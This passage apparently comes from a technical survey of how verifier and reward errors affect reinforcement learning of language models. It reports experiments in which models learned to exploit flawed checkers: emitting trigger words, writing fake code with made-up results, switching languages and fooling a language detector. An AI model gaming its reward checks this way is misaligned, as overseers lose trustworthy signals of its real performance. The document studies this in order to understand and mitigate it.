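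The counting condition is sufficient but not always necessary. Suppose there are two states, at most one is corrupt, and the agent receives the same report in both, that the first state is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. The report must be right, because if it were wrong, both states would be corrupt. If the agent could read each state's reward only in that state, the same two readings would leave three possibilities: both states are worth 0, both are worth 1, or the readings are correct.

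The theorem guarantees a finite expected learning time, but the bound is very loose because the proof relies on random exploration. For ten states, two actions and a longest trip of five steps, the bound is about 20 million steps. Once the agent knows the true rewards, it can compare them with its readings to find the corrupt states, and so recover the structure of the errors too.

Careful human evaluations can satisfy the safe-state condition if the robot receives them in the laboratory. Everitt and colleagues suggest that stories could satisfy the counting condition, because an agent can hear about a situation from many different places. A panel of verifiers could satisfy a similar condition if at most q of them were ever wrong about the same response. Kohli's nine judges were sometimes unanimously wrong, so such a cap can fail.

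Without this kind of feedback, an agent can still limit its losses through quantilisation. In the easy environments described above, it visits every state and then stays in one chosen at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold. Suppose one of 1,000 states is corrupt. At a threshold of 0.968, at least about 32 states qualify, so the agent picks the corrupt one at most about 3% of the time. Its regret is then at most about 0.06 per step. This works only if high true rewards are much more common than corrupt states. Even then, the agent never finds out which states are corrupt.

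### Errors that a language model can learn to trigger

With a verifier, errors often depend on the response, and the model chooses the response. Egashira and colleagues studied the consequences by adding errors to a perfect checker for sums of three to six decimal numbers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on its verdicts for up to 500 steps, then tested both models on 500 new problems with correct scoring:

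| Error added to the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a certain programming word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

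The systematic false negatives did no more harm than random errors, because the models learned to avoid the rejected format. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, because Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo found a way to fool the language detector. But a model can't avoid false negatives if the checker rejects all answers to a category of questions, so it gets no useful signal there.

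Systematic false positives were much more harmful. When the checker accepted near misses, FP rose to almost 1 by about step 50. Nearly every response in a group then earned the same reward, so the model had little to learn from and its accuracy stopped improving. The programming word had a worse effect. The models learned to write what looked like code followed by a made-up result, and lost the ability to do the sums.

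A confusion matrix estimated at the start of training would have wrongly predicted failure for the checker that rejected English. FN began close to 1, so J was close to 0, yet both models learned. An early estimate can also wrongly predict success, because training can collapse even when FP is very low at first and J is close to 1.

Egashira and colleagues trace the outcome to two properties of the trigger. One is how often the model already produces it. The other is its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, under correct scoring, of the responses that contain it. They trained OLMo separately with each of 51 short phrases as the trigger. Four of these runs illustrate the pattern:

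| Responses with the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that tend to accompany good answers led to a plateau. Of the two that tend to accompany bad answers, the common one caused a collapse, while the rare one did little harm because the model learned to answer correctly without it. Every phrase guaranteed a reward, so a model that perfectly maximised its observed reward would have used any of them, but the actual results depended on whether training led the model to the phrase.

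A checker with a lower error rate can even produce a less accurate model. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, it passed fewer wrong answers than when it accepted them on both sides, but the trained models were less accurate. This is probably because one-sided errors teach the model to overestimate or underestimate.

### Errors in real unit tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found much less damage from the natural errors of unit tests. These errors are systematic too, since a faulty program that passes a weak set of tests does so every time. Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 MBPP tasks, one rewarded by the original tests, about three per task, and the other by a newer set of about 105 per task.

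After 400 steps, with five random seeds, the weaker tests had inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the model trained with the stronger tests was only 0.20 points better on problems outside the training set. The 95% upper bound on that difference was 0.75 points, well within the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had registered in advance. This is only limited reassurance, because both versions improved on the original model by only about 2 points, and a loss of 0.75 would be about a third of that gain.

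The model had opportunities to learn from the errors. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every program that passed was a false positive, so all of the positive advantage went to false positives. But the share of false positives among rewarded programs did not grow during training, nor did it grow in 800-step runs with two other model families, although a modest rise in one of them could have gone undetected. Untrained models produced most of the same wrong outputs, which suggests that training on the weak tests rewarded mistakes the models already made and did not teach them new ones.

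### What the model can reach

The two sets of results are consistent if the harm depends on whether the model can find an error and reproduce it, which is the main conclusion of Gupta and Joshi's survey. In the arithmetic experiments, a model that discovered one particular word could use it to earn a reward on every prompt. The unit tests had no such shortcut, because each weak set accepted particular wrong programs for one task. Even on the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs that Zhang examined were different.

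In the arithmetic experiments, errors that were hard to reach also harmed training less. When Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept any response within a certain length range, FP usually stayed below 0.3 and training only slowed. Errors that occur only some of the time are also harder to exploit. When the programming word worked with 50% probability, the models stopped using it and learned almost normally.

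Real verifiers can have reachable errors too. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that accepted stock opening phrases as solutions. During training, 94% of the model's outputs became one such phrase. With another judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

The wrong answer keys that Zhu and Kang studied lie between these extremes. The model can easily reach the error because it already tends to give the wrong answer in the key. But repeating that answer earns no reward on other questions, which may be why accuracy fell by several points rather than collapsing.

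Reachability is still an explanation after the fact. The studies also differ in their tasks, models and length of training, and a larger model might find errors that a small one missed. Using a correct verifier on some training steps offers partial protection. Egashira and colleagues found that one step in ten was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse required every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning.

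### Error rates that drift

A verifier's error rates can change as the model improves, even if nobody is exploiting it. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B (an FP of 0.32), but 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

Weaker models make more obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger models tend to carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent solution. The share of mistakes a verifier rejects can therefore differ between models even if the verifier stays the same. Suppose it rejects 90% of obvious mistakes and 10% of subtle ones. If 70% of a model's mistakes are obvious, the verifier rejects 66% of the model's mistakes overall. If only 10% are obvious, it rejects 18%.

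An early estimate of the matrix can then become badly outdated. Suppose FN stays at 0.1 while FP rises from 0.32 to 0.83, so J falls from 0.58 to 0.07. A correction based on the old rates still gives correct answers an average reward of 1, but the average for wrong answers rises from 0 to 0.88.

The figures from Zhou and colleagues compare two models, not two stages of one training run. Gupta and Joshi cite direct evidence of drift in models that use their own majority answer as the key. In one run, the accuracy of these rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 in roughly 260 steps, while the observed reward kept rising. They still consider drift a hypothesis for verifiers with a trusted answer key.

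Discarding old readings, as Wang and colleagues do, doesn't help if the verifier repeats each new mistake on every reading.

### Separate tables for separate groups

If error rates differ between groups of prompts or responses but are constant within each group, a designer can estimate a separate table for each group. The groups could be based on difficulty. Gupta and Joshi report that the verifiers in Zhou and colleagues' study rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter.

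Errors can also depend on the form of the answer. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) compared checkers with human judgements of 5,556 responses. A checker that compares numbers was right on all answers with units, but on only 75% of those that ended in a full stop. The correlation between errors within a prompt's eight responses also varied, from about 0 for answers with units to 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots.

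Estimating a separate table for each answer form or prompt takes much more data. At a flip rate of 30%, estimating J to within 10% takes about 1,010 labels per class, by the earlier calculation. A single table therefore needs about 2,000 labels, nine answer forms need 18,000, and 10,000 individual prompts need 20 million. If the labelled responses come in groups of eight from the same prompt, with the overall correlation of 0.53 that Xin found, a table for an answer form needs nearly five times as many labels.

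A less demanding use of per-prompt error rates is to find the worst verifiers and repair them. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs for each task and measured how many of the programs that passed the original tests failed the stronger ones. The results predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the training tasks that this audit flagged, 46% of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2% on the rest. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of the false positives.

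However, sixteen samples are too few to estimate the error rate reliably on hard tasks. If only four programs pass and none is a false positive, the true share of false positives could still be as high as 60%. Training later exposed errors in 74 tasks that had looked clean. The audit also uses the stronger tests as ground truth, so it is not label-free.

The designer must also choose the right groups. A table for each answer form misses errors that depend on the opening words, and a table for each prompt goes out of date as the model learns a trigger. Without labels, the designer has to assume that J is positive in every group, and one wrong answer key can make that false for its prompt. As the groups shrink towards single states, the designer needs more of these assumptions, until the agent faces the same problem as in the No Free Lunch theorem, where reversing the true reward of any state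 would not contradict the agent's readings.
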